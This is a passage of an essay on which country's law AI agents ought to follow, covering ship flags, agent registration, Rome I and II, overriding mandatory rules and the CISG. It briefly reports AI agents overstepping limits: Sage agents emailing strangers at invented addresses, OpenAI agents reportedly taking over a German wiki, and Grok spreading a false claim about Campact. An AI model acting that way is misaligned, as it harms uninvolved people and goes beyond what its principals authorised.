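A ship is still subject to the law of its flag wherever it sails. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lauritzen v. Larsen* (1953) is a leading authority on that law, though Justice Scalia cited it in *Hartford Fire* because it limited the reach of an American statute. Larsen, the Danish sailor, had joined a Danish ship in New York under a contract that chose Danish law, and was hurt in Havana harbor. A jury had awarded him $4,267.50 under American law.

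Justice Jackson considered seven connections: the place of the wrong, the flag, the sailor's home or allegiance, the owner's allegiance, the place where Larsen signed the contract, the difficulty of reaching a foreign court, and the location of the court hearing the case. He gave the most weight to the flag. Some lawyers justified this by calling a ship a floating piece of its home country. Jackson also mentioned a more practical reason, that a ship must have some law on board and that law can't change every time the ship enters new waters. An agent whose work moves between data centers needs a stable law for a similar reason.

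Jackson gave little weight to the place of hiring because ships take on crew wherever they need them. He also thought that if the port of hiring determined a sailor's rights, owners might hire fewer people in the countries that protected sailors best. Applying the user's law to AI agents could similarly lead companies to avoid users in countries with strong laws.

By custom, a port's government leaves discipline and other events that affect only a foreign ship and its people to the flag state, but not events that disturb the peace of the port. A sailor who robs a bar in Havana is subject to Cuban law. An agent's logs and its handling of its user's files are a bit like a ship's internal matters, but a report that exposes a stranger in Germany is more like the robbery.

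Owners can also choose the flag. Jackson noted that many American shipowners were already registering abroad to escape strict shipping laws, and that some countries eagerly offered them registration. Sailors' unions call these foreign flags "flags of convenience". Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's shipping by tonnage, most of it for foreign owners. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term.

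Shipping's best-known rule is that the flag state's law governs a ship, but other countries have found ways to limit the damage. In *Hellenic Lines v. Rhoditis* (1970), the US Supreme Court applied American injury law to a Greek-registered ship because the company ran its business largely from New York and its main owner lived in the United States. Countries also inspect foreign ships in their ports and can detain unsafe ones.

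### A home state for agents

A registered home state would give an agent something like a nationality of its own. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that firms must register with a state to sue and be sued in its courts, and that agents have no equivalent. Two governments have proposed versions of such registration.

In 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to allow companies run by AI agents or robots, with or without human shareholders. According to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), a human would still be liable for the company's debts. Futurism reported that President Javier Milei is offering the new companies along with low corporate taxes and no AI regulation. The offer is similar to what a flag of convenience gives a shipowner. One critic, quoted in PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human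 Boss*, called the plan "programmed impunity".

The government disagrees. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reported that the minister Federico Sturzenegger told senators there was no reason to expect AI-run companies to be less safe. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had warned that legal status would give such companies access to financial and political systems. Milei's office replied in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026) that Harari had once praised limited liability as one of humanity's most ingenious inventions.

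Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, has a more cautious plan. A draft of the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create an "artificial intelligence company" and a supervised program for testing it. Delaware's secretary of state and the head of the AI company Norm Ai argued for the plan in Fortune (2026), saying that a legal identity would give people who are harmed a defined entity to bring claims against. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* noted that the secretary of state would run the program and that Norm Ai is building it.

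Neither plan would make the user's law the agent's law. Whoever sets up the company, which could easily be the deployer, would choose where to register it. Countries generally recognize each other's companies, but a Delaware company that does business in Munich still has to obey German law there. Other countries might not even recognize these new companies. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) warn in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that countries may classify AI systems differently, which would create new conflicts of laws.

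Most other proposals use registration to identify who is responsible for an agent. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, take shipping as their model, mainly for its tracking systems, which would make agents visible to regulators. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an identifier that works like a license plate. Other parties wouldn't learn the principal's name, but a registry could trace the agent to a legally responsible person if something went wrong. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three levels of registration, the highest of which requires a surety bond (money set aside to cover claims).

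A car with French plates has to drive on the left in London. Its plate helps the police find the owner but doesn't determine which law the driver must follow. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) compares agent registration to ship registries, but it also treats registration and governing law separately. It proposes tying each agent to an identified person and letting the parties choose a law in each contract. This should work well between businesses, but the German man has no contract in which to choose a law.

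Registration could still make a user-based rule easier to apply if the record included the user's country of residence. But letting the place of registration decide which law an agent follows would be risky. Unlike registering a ship abroad, registering an agent abroad involves no physical object, so a company could move a million agents to a new register in an afternoon.

### Several passports, several users

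Both versions of the user's law assume that each person has one home and one nationality, so dual nationals are an obvious difficulty. Oxford University Press' *Kawakita v. United States* recounts the case of Tomoya Kawakita, an American and Japanese citizen who worked at a Japanese mine that used prisoners of war during the Second World War. After he returned to the United States, a jury convicted him of treason for mistreating American prisoners. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by four votes to three, so he still had duties as an American even while living in Japan as a Japanese citizen.

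A treaty signed at The Hague in 1930 requires other countries to recognize only one of a dual national's citizenships, either that of the country where the person mainly lives or that of the country with which the person seems most closely connected. This often amounts to a residence test. The 1951 Refugee Convention also uses where a refugee lives, rather than nationality, to decide which law governs matters such as marriage. A strict nationality rule would make an exile's agent follow the censorship laws of the government the exile had escaped, at least where those laws cover citizens abroad. It would also give the agent of a stateless user no law to follow.

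European inheritance law has also moved toward residence. Hungary and France have replaced the rules that referred Sándor Farkas's inheritance from one country to the other. For deaths since August 2015, most EU countries, including these two, start with the law of the country where the person habitually lived. French law would now normally govern Farkas's whole estate, unless he had chosen the law of his nationality in a will.

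Neither rule works well for companies. Suppose an employee in Warsaw gives an agent a task for a firm registered in Delaware with its head office in Toronto. The employee is the user, but the firm is the principal, and the agent could reasonably apply the law of any of the three places. If it applies the law of the place of registration, the firm can choose its law by choosing where to register, as a shipowner can. If it applies the law of the employee's location, the firm can send awkward requests through whichever office has the most favorable law. A rule based on the office that actually manages the work is harder to manipulate, though the agent may not know which office that is. Government users raise further problems, because officials posted abroad may have immunity from local courts.

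An agent can also have several users at once. Suppose the French user in Dubai is writing the report with a colleague in San Francisco, and both can instruct the agent. If the agent follows the law of whoever presses "publish", they will have the colleague press it to avoid the stricter law. If the report must satisfy every user's law, the agent must again obey several laws at once (cumulative compliance), though only those of its users. This second rule is probably better when users are working on one report together, but it would be absurd for a customer service agent to apply a Dubai customer's law to an unrelated customer in San Francisco.

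Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents, whose immediate user is then software with no residence or nationality. The first agent would have to pass on the original user's country with the task. Hadfield and colleagues want agent identifiers to track copying, merging and authorization, which would help, and the record could include the user's country without the user's name. But another company may run the second agent and have it follow a different rule. If the agent in Dubai can't publish the report, it shouldn't ask an agent in California to publish it, even if the second agent would regard the request as lawful.

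## The law of the people affected

The man in Germany did not choose the agent or the law it follows, and he may not know the agent exists until a neighbor reads about his conviction. If the agent followed the law of the person affected, it would have to treat him as German law requires, no matter who gave it the task.

### Why the affected party has the best claim

If the man loses his job or his friends because of the report, he will lose them in Germany. The German government has the clearest reason to protect him, and German voters decide how much protection people there get. The rule would also protect him equally against agents from California and China, and a deployer couldn't weaken that protection by moving its offices.

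The California company has no vote in Germany, but like Post's bookseller it can avoid the foreign law by leaving people there alone, while the man has no way to avoid the agent. As in Gutnick, the company can also tell in advance whose law it will face. The deployer's own government may also have a reason to care about harm abroad. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that international law arguably requires states to try to prevent agents on their territory from harming people elsewhere.

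Following the affected party's law is less attractive when that party is powerful. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, so an agent that followed this rule would have judged the German comedian Jan Böhmermann's poem about President Erdoğan by Turkish law. A designer could limit the rule to private individuals, but would then need another rule for politicians.

### Article 4 of Rome II

European courts already use a version of this rule for most civil wrongs. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), usually called Rome II, covers claims over matters such as accidents, defective products and unfair competition. It applies in every EU country except Denmark, and Britain kept it after Brexit. Under Article 4, courts start with the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the person who caused it acted elsewhere.

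Suppose an agent working for a firm in Milan sends a wrong command that shuts off the heating in a Polish greenhouse, and the plants die. Polish law governs the grower's claim. If an Austrian who invested in the greenhouse also loses money, that loss is an indirect consequence, so Austrian law doesn't apply. The CJEU applied the same rule in 2015, when a father in Romania sought compensation for his daughter's death in a road accident in Italy. He suffered his loss in Romania, but the court treated it as an indirect consequence of the accident, so Italian law governed. Without this limit, an agent would have to trace the indirect effects of each act from country to country.

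Article 4 has two exceptions. If the person who caused the damage and the person who suffered it live in the same country, that country's law applies. A grower who lived in Milan would therefore claim under Italian law, even though the greenhouse was in Poland. The court can also apply the law of another country that is "manifestly more closely connected" with the case, for instance because the two sides already had a contract there. Both exceptions would suit an agent, because the two sides already share the law or have dealt with it before.

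Rome II also covers damage that is likely to occur, so a court can apply it before any harm is done, which is when an agent has to decide what to do. The court also takes account of the safety rules in force where the defendant acted.

The European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2025) found that the general rule had caused few problems, though purely financial losses were one exception. If false information wipes out an investment, the damage might be located where the investor lives, at the bank that holds the account or on the stock exchange. The Commission also considered a special rule for AI but decided it was probably too early, because member states had seen few cases involving AI and legal systems had not yet settled whether the producer or the user of an AI system should be mainly liable.

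### Pollution and the choice between two laws

The affected party's law may protect that person less than the deployer's law would. For example, a factory in a country with strict pollution laws might be upstream of a country with weak ones. Under Article 4 alone, farmers downstream could recover only the damages that the weaker laws allowed, and the factory would benefit from putting its waste pipe near the border. Article 7 therefore lets victims of environmental damage choose instead the law of the country where the pollution began. The EU's legislators called this "discriminating in favour of the person sustaining the damage".

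This rule works in court because the victim is there to choose which law applies. An agent running the factory must act before anyone makes a claim, so it can be sure of complying only if it satisfies both laws, even if the pollution reaches just one farmer. Extending Article 7 to other harms would help a person in a country with little privacy law whose data is handled by a German company's agent, but it would also double the number of laws the agent had to check.

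### Why Rome II leaves out the man's claim

Rome II excludes privacy and defamation, so it doesn't settle which law governs the German man's claim. According to the European Commission, the governments negotiating it could not agree on what should determine the governing law. Countries balance freedom of expression against privacy and reputation differently, sometimes in their constitutions. British law at the time favored people suing for defamation much more than most other EU members' laws did. A rule based on the place of damage could have exposed a Swedish newspaper to English law whenever it harmed somebody's reputation in London.

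Each country therefore still uses its own choice-of-law rules for these claims. Germany applies the law of the place where the defendant acted, unless the victim chooses the law of the place where the injury occurred. The man could probably choose German law. In an English defamation case, the double actionability rule would require his claim to succeed under two laws. The Commission found that claimants often sue wherever the law suits them best, sometimes in a country with little connection to the dispute.

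A German court has already applied German law to an American company's AI. In August 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted on X that Campact, a German campaigning association, received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any. In LG Hamburg's *Beschluss vom 23.09.2025* (2025), a regional court ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judges applied the German Civil Code without discussing whether another country's law might govern. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* points out that they based their jurisdiction on the post's German language, audience and subject, not on Grok's availability in Germany.

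The European Commission now sees good reasons to consider bringing privacy and defamation into Rome II. Both were still outside it in January 2026, when *EAPIL YRN 5th Research Project* (Codazzi, Eichmüller and Pasqua, 2026) described the differing national rules. The Commission's *Review of EU rules on jurisdiction* (2026), announced in September 2026, concerns a separate regulation on which courts can hear a case.

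### An email to Rob Pike

An agent can follow the law of the person it affects only if it knows who that person is and where they live. At Christmas 2025 an American nonprofit called Sage told a group of AI agents to perform random acts of kindness. One of them sent a thank-you email to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, and he was furious.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's logs to reconstruct how the agent emailed Pike an unsolicited thank-you note. The agent found his email address in the public record of a software change. The address ended in golang.org, which doesn't reveal a country. The agent sent the email at 18:43 UTC, and Pike's inbox showed 5:43 a.m., eleven hours ahead of UTC, as Sydney is in December. Few countries, if any, forbid such a note, so his location probably made no legal difference,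 though it would have mattered if the agent had been selling something.

Agents in the same project had earlier sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks, inventing most of the addresses. An invented address may belong to nobody or to a stranger in any country. Sage has since told its agents not to send unsolicited email.

Sometimes the affected parties are identified only much later. According to Benton (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, outside researchers discovered in 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki months before. The researchers soon found more sites that the agents had reached, as Nolan (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

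Even if the agent knows everyone involved, it has to decide whose interests count. The report on the German man might help a woman in Vienna who is thinking of lending him money. Only damage matters under Rome II, so an agent that copied it would give her interests no weight. If the agent counts her as an affected party, it has to consider both German and Austrian law, which may conflict.

Whether a loss counts as damage is a legal question. If an agent moves a firm's orders from a factory in Mexico to one in Vietnam, the Mexican factory loses money, but losing a customer to a competitor is not usually a legal wrong. A court can wait for the factory to sue and explain why the loss was wrongful, but the agent would have to check Mexican law just to find out whether the factory had a claim.

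### Ten thousand readers

Suppose an American online shop asks its agent to advertise melatonin, a sleeping aid, to 10,000 people in 40 countries. Of these, 7,000 live in the United States, 1,500 in Canada, 800 in Britain and 400 in Australia. The other 300 are spread over 36 countries, about eight in each. American shops sell melatonin freely. In Britain it is a prescription medicine, so advertising it to the public is illegal, and Australia has similar restrictions.

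If the agent sends separate emails, it can apply each recipient's law to that recipient's email. It leaves out the British and Australian addresses and still sends the advertisement to the Americans. The agent has up to 40 laws to check, but each email has to satisfy only one.

Now suppose the same 10,000 people belong to an online forum, and the shop wants a single post there. That post has to satisfy all 40 laws, so the British ban determines what 7,000 Americans can read. Applying the affected party's law then amounts to cumulative compliance, except that it leaves out the laws of countries where nobody is affected. The agent could avoid this if the forum let it hide the post from British and Australian members, but some acts can't be limited to certain countries. A correction to widely used software, for example, reaches everybody who installs it.

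European courts have a similar problem with online wrongs that cause damage in many countries. The Commission calls the result a "mosaic" of laws. In group claims, courts have to locate the damage separately for each victim, and some governments suggested dividing the victims into batches by applicable law. A court can award each batch a different sum, but the agent has to make a single decision for everyone about whether to publish the forum post.

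### Three ways to shorten the list

The agent could consider only effects it can foresee. Rome II has a similar limit for defective products. A manufacturer may be liable under the law of the victim's home country if the product was marketed there, but the manufacturer's home law applies if it could not reasonably have foreseen that marketing. Such a limit would excuse an agent from following the law of a wholly unexpected place that its email reached. It would not have excused an agent that could have found Pike's country with a quick search. It also would not exclude any of the 40 countries' laws for the forum post if members' profiles show where they live. As agents get better at predicting the effects of their acts, this limit will exclude fewer laws.

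Another option is to consider only substantial effects. Rome II uses this idea for cartels that affect several countries' markets. A victim who sues in the defendant's home country can base the claim on that country's law alone, provided its market is among those "directly and substantially" affected. For the forum post, a designer would have to pick a threshold, and the choice matters a great deal:

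| Limit | Laws the post must satisfy | Readers whose own law the agent ignores |
|---|---:|---:|
| None, or foreseeable effects only | 40 | 0 |
| At least 1% of readers | 4 | 300 |
| At least 5% of readers | 3 | 700 |
| At least 10% of readers | 2 | 1,500 |
| Country with the most readers | 1 | 3,000 |

If a country's law counts only when the country has at least 5% of the readers, the British ban counts but Australia's similar restrictions don't, because Australia has only 4%. With a 10% threshold, neither counts and the agent can publish. People in small countries would lose most from any threshold. Iceland would rarely have 5% of a worldwide audience, even if a deployer's agents, reaching eight Icelanders at a time, reached most of the country over a year. The designer could add up the effects of all the deployer's agents, but somebody would have to keep track of the total.

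The last option is to follow the law of the place where most of the effect falls. In 2012 the European Parliament asked for a rule like this for privacy and defamation, and *Report of European Parliament on Future Choice of Law Rule* (Cuniberti, 2012) reproduces the text. The proposed rule applies the law of the country where the most significant damage occurs or is likely to occur. If the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen substantial consequences there, the law of the defendant's home country applies instead. For print and broadcasting, the rule uses the country the publisher mainly targets, judged by language and by each country's share of the audience.

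Counting readers always produces a single law, but the agent would then show 800 people in Britain an advertisement that is illegal there. Counting would also favor large countries, and it can miss the person who suffers most. If the post accidentally included the medical record of a patient in Portugal, the patient would suffer far more than all the American readers together. The agent should therefore weigh the harm, as the Parliament's general test does, and not just count the people.

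Nearly all the harm to the German man would occur in Germany, where he lives, and the agent knows this before it publishes. So none of the three limits would excuse it from German law, and it would have to leave out his conviction or his name. The Parliament's proposal might have led to a different result in court, because it applied the publisher's home law to orders to stop publication. If the California company counted as the publisher, a court might have had to let the report appear and then award the man damages under German law. An agent that relied on that result to publish would be behaving like a henchman.

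## A baseline law with overriding mandatory rules

An agent that follows a single governing law has a manageable amount of law to read, but it will sometimes break rules that another country considers very important. As a compromise, the agent could follow a baseline law by default and depart from it only where another connected country has an overriding mandatory rule. Such a rule is one a country considers so important that it applies whatever law otherwise governs. The baseline could be the law of the deployer, the user or the affected party. European courts have decided contract cases in roughly this way for decades.

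### Contracts under Rome I

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), usually called Rome I, lets the parties to a contract choose the law that governs it. If they don't choose, the law of the seller's or service provider's home country usually applies.

Like consumers, employees keep certain protections whatever law the contract names. Under Article 8, these come from the country where they normally work. Suppose a company in Dublin hires a programmer to work in Lisbon, and they choose Irish law for the contract. Irish law governs it, but the programmer keeps any Portuguese protections that a contract can't remove. Three months on a project in Berlin would not change this, because Portugal would still be the normal place of work.

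Article 9 defines overriding mandatory rules as those a country regards as crucial for safeguarding public interests such as its political, social or economic organization. Most countries have many rules that a contract can't set aside, but under the regulation, courts should treat only a much smaller group of them as overriding.

A court may always apply its own country's overriding rules. It may also give effect to those of the country where the parties have to carry out the contract, but only if they make carrying it out unlawful, and only after considering their purpose and the consequences. For example, if an Austrian dealer promises to export an antiquity from Egypt to a buyer in Milan, an Italian court that applies Austrian law to the sale could still give effect to Egypt's export ban.

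### French builders in Belgium

In *Arblade* (1999), a Court of Justice case, two French construction companies sent workers to Belgium to build sugar silos. Belgian inspectors asked for the staff records that Belgian law required. The companies replied that they had complied with French law, and Belgium prosecuted them. Belgium classed all its worker-protection laws as public-order legislation, which binds everyone on its territory.

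The court defined public-order legislation in nearly the same words that Article 9 later used for overriding rules. But it held that a country can't exempt a rule from EU law by calling it public-order legislation. Belgium could apply a rule to the French companies only if the rule served an important public interest that French law didn't already protect, and only as far as necessary.

According to a Court of Justice press release (1999), Belgium could require the companies to pay its minimum wage, provided the rules were clear enough to support a prosecution. It could charge them for Belgian worker benefit schemes only if the workers gained something they didn't already have in France. It could not require the companies to keep staff records in Belgium for five years just to make inspections easier.

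An AI agent could use a similar test to shorten its list of foreign rules. It could skip a foreign rule if the baseline law already protects the same people from the same harm about as well.

The Posted Workers Directive of 1996, which did not yet apply when the French companies built the silos, replaced some of this case-by-case analysis with a fixed list. An employer that temporarily sends workers to another EU country can keep their contracts under home-state law, but it must also follow the host state's rules on working hours, paid holidays, pay, agency work, health and safety, protection of pregnant women and young people, and equal treatment. Workers keep any home-state terms that are better for them.

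The list also limits what the host state can demand. In *Laval un Partneri Ltd v Svenska Byggnadsarbetareförbundet and Others* (2007), Swedish unions had blockaded a Latvian company's building site to make it accept terms beyond the directive's minimums. The Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow the blockade.

### Sales agents who lost their contracts

Two cases concerned commercial agents, businesses that find customers for another company. An EU directive guarantees them a payment when the other company ends the relationship.

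In *Ingmar GB* (2000), a British company, Ingmar, sold a California manufacturer's products in Britain under a contract that chose California law. After the contract ended in 1996, Ingmar asked for compensation, and the English High Court refused because California law governed. The Court of Justice held that the EU directive on commercial agents protects any commercial agent working in the EU, and that a foreign company could not avoid it "by the simple expedient of a choice-of-law clause". The judges reasoned that the directive protects fair competition across the EU as well as the agents.

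The Court of Justice's *United Antwerp Maritime Agencies (Unamar) NV v Navigation Maritime Bulgare* (2013) involved two EU countries. Unamar, a Belgian company, had worked for a Bulgarian shipping line under a contract that chose Bulgarian law. When the line ended the relationship, Unamar claimed almost €850,000 under Belgian law. Bulgaria had properly implemented the directive, but Belgium gave commercial agents more protection than the directive required.

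The court held that judges must interpret the exception for overriding rules strictly, because businesses should normally be able to rely on the law they chose. A Belgian court could set Bulgarian law aside only if a detailed assessment showed that Belgium's legislature had considered the extra protection crucial. The Belgian court had to look at the Belgian statute's wording, its overall structure and the circumstances in which the legislature adopted it.

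Belgium's Supreme Court decided in September 2014 that Belgian law overrode the choice of Bulgarian law, according to Lexgo's *Supreme Court rules that Belgian commercial agency law is mandatory*. So even a strict test leaves national judges considerable room to favor their own law.

### A Greek teacher in Germany

Grigorios Nikiforidis taught at a Greek state-run school in Germany, and German law governed his contract. According to *ECJ (Grand Chamber) 18 October 2016, case C-135/15 (Nikiforidis), Applicable law* (2016), Greece cut his pay sharply between 2010 and 2012 under laws that implemented its agreements with international creditors. He sued in Germany for the missing money, and Greece argued that the German court should respect the Greek laws.

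The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the German court could not apply the Greek laws as overriding rules. Article 9 covers only the overriding rules of the court's own country and of the country where the parties carry out the contract, and in this case both were Germany. The treaty that Rome I replaced let courts give effect to the overriding rules of any country closely connected with the case, though Germany and Britain had opted out of that part.

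Under the ruling, a court may still take another country's overriding rules into account, but only as facts and only if the governing law makes such facts relevant. It would treat the Greek pay law much as it might treat a strike or a flood that affected the contract. The blog Conflict of Laws describes this as confirming an existing practice of German courts. Germany's Federal Labor Court nevertheless ruled for Nikiforidis in 2017, finding that German law did not oblige him to accept the cut.

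Lehmann and Ungerer (2018), in *Applying or Taking Account of Foreign Overriding Mandatory Provisions*, call the distinction between applying a rule and taking account of it sophism. The distinction causes particular trouble for a law-following agent because, if a foreign ban is only a fact, it matters mainly because the police might arrest the user or customs might stop a shipment. Even a henchman with no commitment to obeying the law would consider those risks.

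Foreign rules are more useful as facts when they show what counts as careful behavior. Under Article 17 of Rome II, the European Union's regulation on civil wrongs, a court judging someone's conduct takes account of the safety and conduct rules in force where and when the person acted. If a driver from Munich injures a passenger from Munich in Edinburgh, German law governs the claim because both live in Germany. But the court looks at British traffic rules to decide whether the driver was careful, since keeping to the right would be dangerous in Edinburgh. An agent steering a delivery robot there should also follow the local traffic rules, whatever its baseline law is.

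### A procedure for an agent

A designer could turn this into five steps:

1. Identify the baseline. For a contract, this may be the law the parties chose. Otherwise it is the default the designer selected.
2. List the other states with a recognized connection to the act, such as those where the user is or where affected parties live.
3. Retrieve those states' overriding rules on the subject, and the safety rules of any place where the act will physically happen.
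4. Test the act against the baseline and the retrieved rules. If an overriding rule contradicts the baseline, follow the overriding rule.
5. If the act fails the test, look for a narrower version that passes. If there is none, refuse or ask a human.

Kolt and colleagues suggest some of the technology this approach needs. An agent could consult regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law as it works, and its system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model) could contain rules on jurisdiction. The prompt could specify the baseline law, and the databases could include the overriding rules.

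This procedure usually permits more than cumulative compliance does. Let P₁ be the set of acts that the baseline law permits, P₂ the set that another country's law permits, and O₂ the set that the other country's overriding rules alone would permit. O₂ includes everything in P₂ and usually much more, because the country's ordinary rules don't restrict it. Cumulative compliance limits the agent to P₁ ∩ P₂, while the layered procedure allows anything in P₁ ∩ O₂, which is usually larger.

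The procedure also resolves some true conflicts. Suppose the bank's duty to keep records for five years comes from its baseline law, and its duty to delete them after three comes from another country's overriding rule. The agent then deletes the records after three years. This breaks the baseline law, and the bank could be fined.

### The report under two baselines

California law, the baseline, allows the report on the German man, so the agent then checks the overriding rules of the UAE, Germany and France. The UAE's cybercrime law is a criminal statute that covers people who publish from Dubai, so it probably counts as overriding. The agent therefore has to ask what the report is for, and it refuses if the user wants to harm the man.

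German law on old convictions is harder to classify. Its constitutional basis suggests that Germany considers it crucial. But German courts use ordinary choice-of-law rules for claims like the man's and sometimes apply foreign law to them, which suggests that it is not overriding in the sense of Article 9. The GDPR's limits on using criminal records are a better candidate because the regulation specifies where it applies, though it may not cover a California company serving a customer in Dubai.

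If neither counts, a user with a harmless motive gets the full report. A UAE statute would then protect the man more than his own country's constitution would, which is a strange result. A designer could avoid it by adding private individuals' privacy to the list of overriding subjects, so that the agent would leave out the man's name or his conviction.

With German law as the baseline, the agent leaves one of these out before it looks at any other country's law. It still has to ask about the user's motive, because publishing the rest of the report could break UAE law if readers could still identify the man.

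California might object that free speech is at least as fundamental as anything on Germany's list. The agent wouldn't breach the First Amendment by staying silent, but a designer could still let a fundamental right in one country override a ban in another. The agent would then publish the conviction even with German law as its baseline, and the man would lose the protection the baseline was meant to give him. If only bans and duties can override the baseline, the procedure gives no weight to California's interest in open trials, which is also true of cumulative compliance.

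If privacy is not on the list, the two baselines lead to different decisions about the conviction, so the designer still has to choose the baseline carefully.

### Who decides which rules override

Under Article 9, each country decides which of its rules it regards as crucial. Arblade and Unamar require courts to check those decisions, but no court does so for the whole world. If agents accepted every country's claim that a rule is overriding, a country could make foreign agents obey any rule by calling it that. If the developer decided which rules were overriding, O'Keefe and colleagues' objection to developers choosing values would apply.

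An agent could apply the Unamar test itself by studying each statute's wording and history, but Belgian courts had trouble agreeing on the one statute in that case. A commercial court in Antwerp decided in 2009 that it was overriding, an appeals court disagreed in 2010, and the Supreme Court settled the matter only in 2014. An agent could read the materials much faster than the judges did, but reading faster would not have resolved their disagreement.

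Courts also have the advantage of belonging to one country. A German court can apply Germany's overriding rules and ignore most other countries', but an agent has no court of its own. It could copy the limit in Nikiforidis by counting only the overriding rules of the place where the act happens, which would work for booking a hotel in Lisbon. But for the report, that place might be Dubai, where the user publishes it, or Germany, where it does the damage.

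Rome I covers only civil and commercial matters, so a designer must decide separately which criminal laws override the baseline. A rule that all of them do would be easy to apply, but the agent would then have to obey Turkey's ban on insulting its president whenever Turkey had a recognized connection to the act. Limiting the rule to serious crimes would bring back the disagreement over which crimes are serious.

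### When two overriding rules collide

An overriding rule takes priority over the baseline law, but the procedure doesn't rank overriding rules from different countries. A court can usually resolve a conflict between two such rules by preferring its own country's rule. Lawmakers occasionally write a tie-breaker, which an agent should use where one exists. For example, under Article 7 of Rome I, if one EU country requires insurance for a risk located in another and their laws contradict each other, the law of the country that requires the insurance prevails.

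Trade with Cuba is a harder case. The American embargo covers foreign companies that Americans own, and since 1996 an EU regulation has forbidden companies in the EU to comply with it. Suppose a Hamburg company with an American parent uses an agent to handle orders, and an order arrives from Havana. The agent breaks American law if it fills the order and EU law if it refuses because of the embargo. The company could lawfully turn down the order for a genuine commercial reason, but the agent can't invent one, and its logs may show why it refused.

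Asking a human is useful here because the EU regulation lets the European Commission authorize a company to comply with the embargo if not complying would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's. The agent could hold the order while the company's lawyers apply. If the Commission refuses, someone at the company has to decide which law to break.

### A closed list or an open test

The Posted Workers Directive gives courts a closed list of subjects, while Article 9 gives them an open test. A closed list suits software better because lawyers can prepare the relevant rules in advance, users can find out what to expect, and a regulator can check whether the agent followed the rules. But a list will miss problems that nobody anticipated, and a developer writing one alone would lack the parliament and court that helped EU governments agree on theirs.

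Closed lists can also grow. In 2018 the EU revised the directive to cover all compulsory elements of pay instead of only minimum rates, and added rules on workers' accommodation. Once a posting has lasted 12 months, or 18 if the employer gives reasons for an extension, nearly all of the host state's employment rules apply. An employer therefore has to follow much of two countries' employment law during a long posting.

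An agent's list could grow in the same way until O₂ was little larger than P₂, and the procedure would then amount to cumulative compliance. Even a short list may not help with acts that reach many countries. Britain's ban on advertising prescription medicines protects public health, so it would be on almost any list and would still prohibit the online shop's forum post about melatonin. The shop would gain only the freedom to ignore minor rules, such as a foreign requirement about how to display prices.

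The 2018 revision suggests a way to keep the list short for most tasks. An agent that sends one email to Poland could follow only Poland's most important rules, while one that runs a Polish warehouse every day could follow nearly all the Polish law that applies to the work. The designer would have to count a series of short tasks together so that a deployer couldn't split up the work to stay below the threshold.

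A designer could also combine the two approaches by having the agent apply a closed list automatically and use an open test only to decide when to consult a human. The directive similarly lets host states go beyond its list for reasons of public policy. Combining the approaches seems better than letting the agent decide by itself which of a country's laws are crucial, but it could send people a lot of questions.

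The EU AI Act would be hard to classify under an open test. It applies to some companies outside the EU, including those whose AI systems produce output that people use in the EU. Legal scholars have debated whether EU regulations that set their own reach this way, such as the GDPR, are overriding rules in the sense of Article 9. The same question arises for the AI Act, but its duties vary so much that one answer seems unlikely to fit the whole act.

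Many of those duties, such as testing and documentation, fall on the companies that build or deploy AI systems. Regulators can enforce these duties without relying on Article 9. Whether the duties are overriding matters mainly in private lawsuits, for instance if a company argues that a contract choosing California law excuses it from them.

The act also requires providers to ensure that AI systems tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An agent has to carry out that duty as it works. A closed list could name the duty, so that an agent with a California baseline would identify itself when it emailed a stranger in Munich, without predicting how a court would classify the rule.

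## Uniform commercial law and transnational norms

All the rules considered so far require an agent to follow the law of at least one country. In business deals, an agent could instead follow rules that governments and trade bodies have written for use across borders. A buyer and a seller who both follow such rules don't have to argue about whose national law is better, and an agent working for either of them has one text to read instead of two.

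### The sales convention

The best-known example is the 1980 United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods, or CISG. It had 97 parties by September 2026, according to the status list of UNCITRAL (2026), the UN commission that drafts international trade law. The parties include the United States, China, Japan and most EU countries, but not Britain, India, Ireland or the UAE.

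The convention applies automatically to sales between businesses in two member states. Suppose an agent for a tile maker in Valencia sells to a builder in Osaka, and the contract doesn't name a law. Spain and Japan are both members, so the convention governs the sale even if neither company has heard of it. If the builder is in Manchester, a court first has to select a national law under its usual rules, because the United Kingdom isn't a member. The court will usually select the seller's law, which here is Spanish law and includes the convention. Some members, including the United States, have opted out of this second route.

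To apply the main test, an agent needs to know only the two places of business, but it also has to be open about them. The convention doesn't apply if one side had no way of knowing, when it made the contract, that the other was abroad. An agent that conceals its principal's location could therefore change the law that governs the sale. Server locations matter less. In Mauritius, *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026) provides that a location is not a place of business merely because it houses a company's equipment, and that a national domain name creates no presumption about where a company is.

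The parties can exclude the CISG, but choosing Spanish law usually isn't enough, since Spanish law includes the convention. Lawyers who want the Spanish civil code instead have to add that the CISG doesn't apply. An agent that copies a short clause from an old contract could easily leave out that exclusion.

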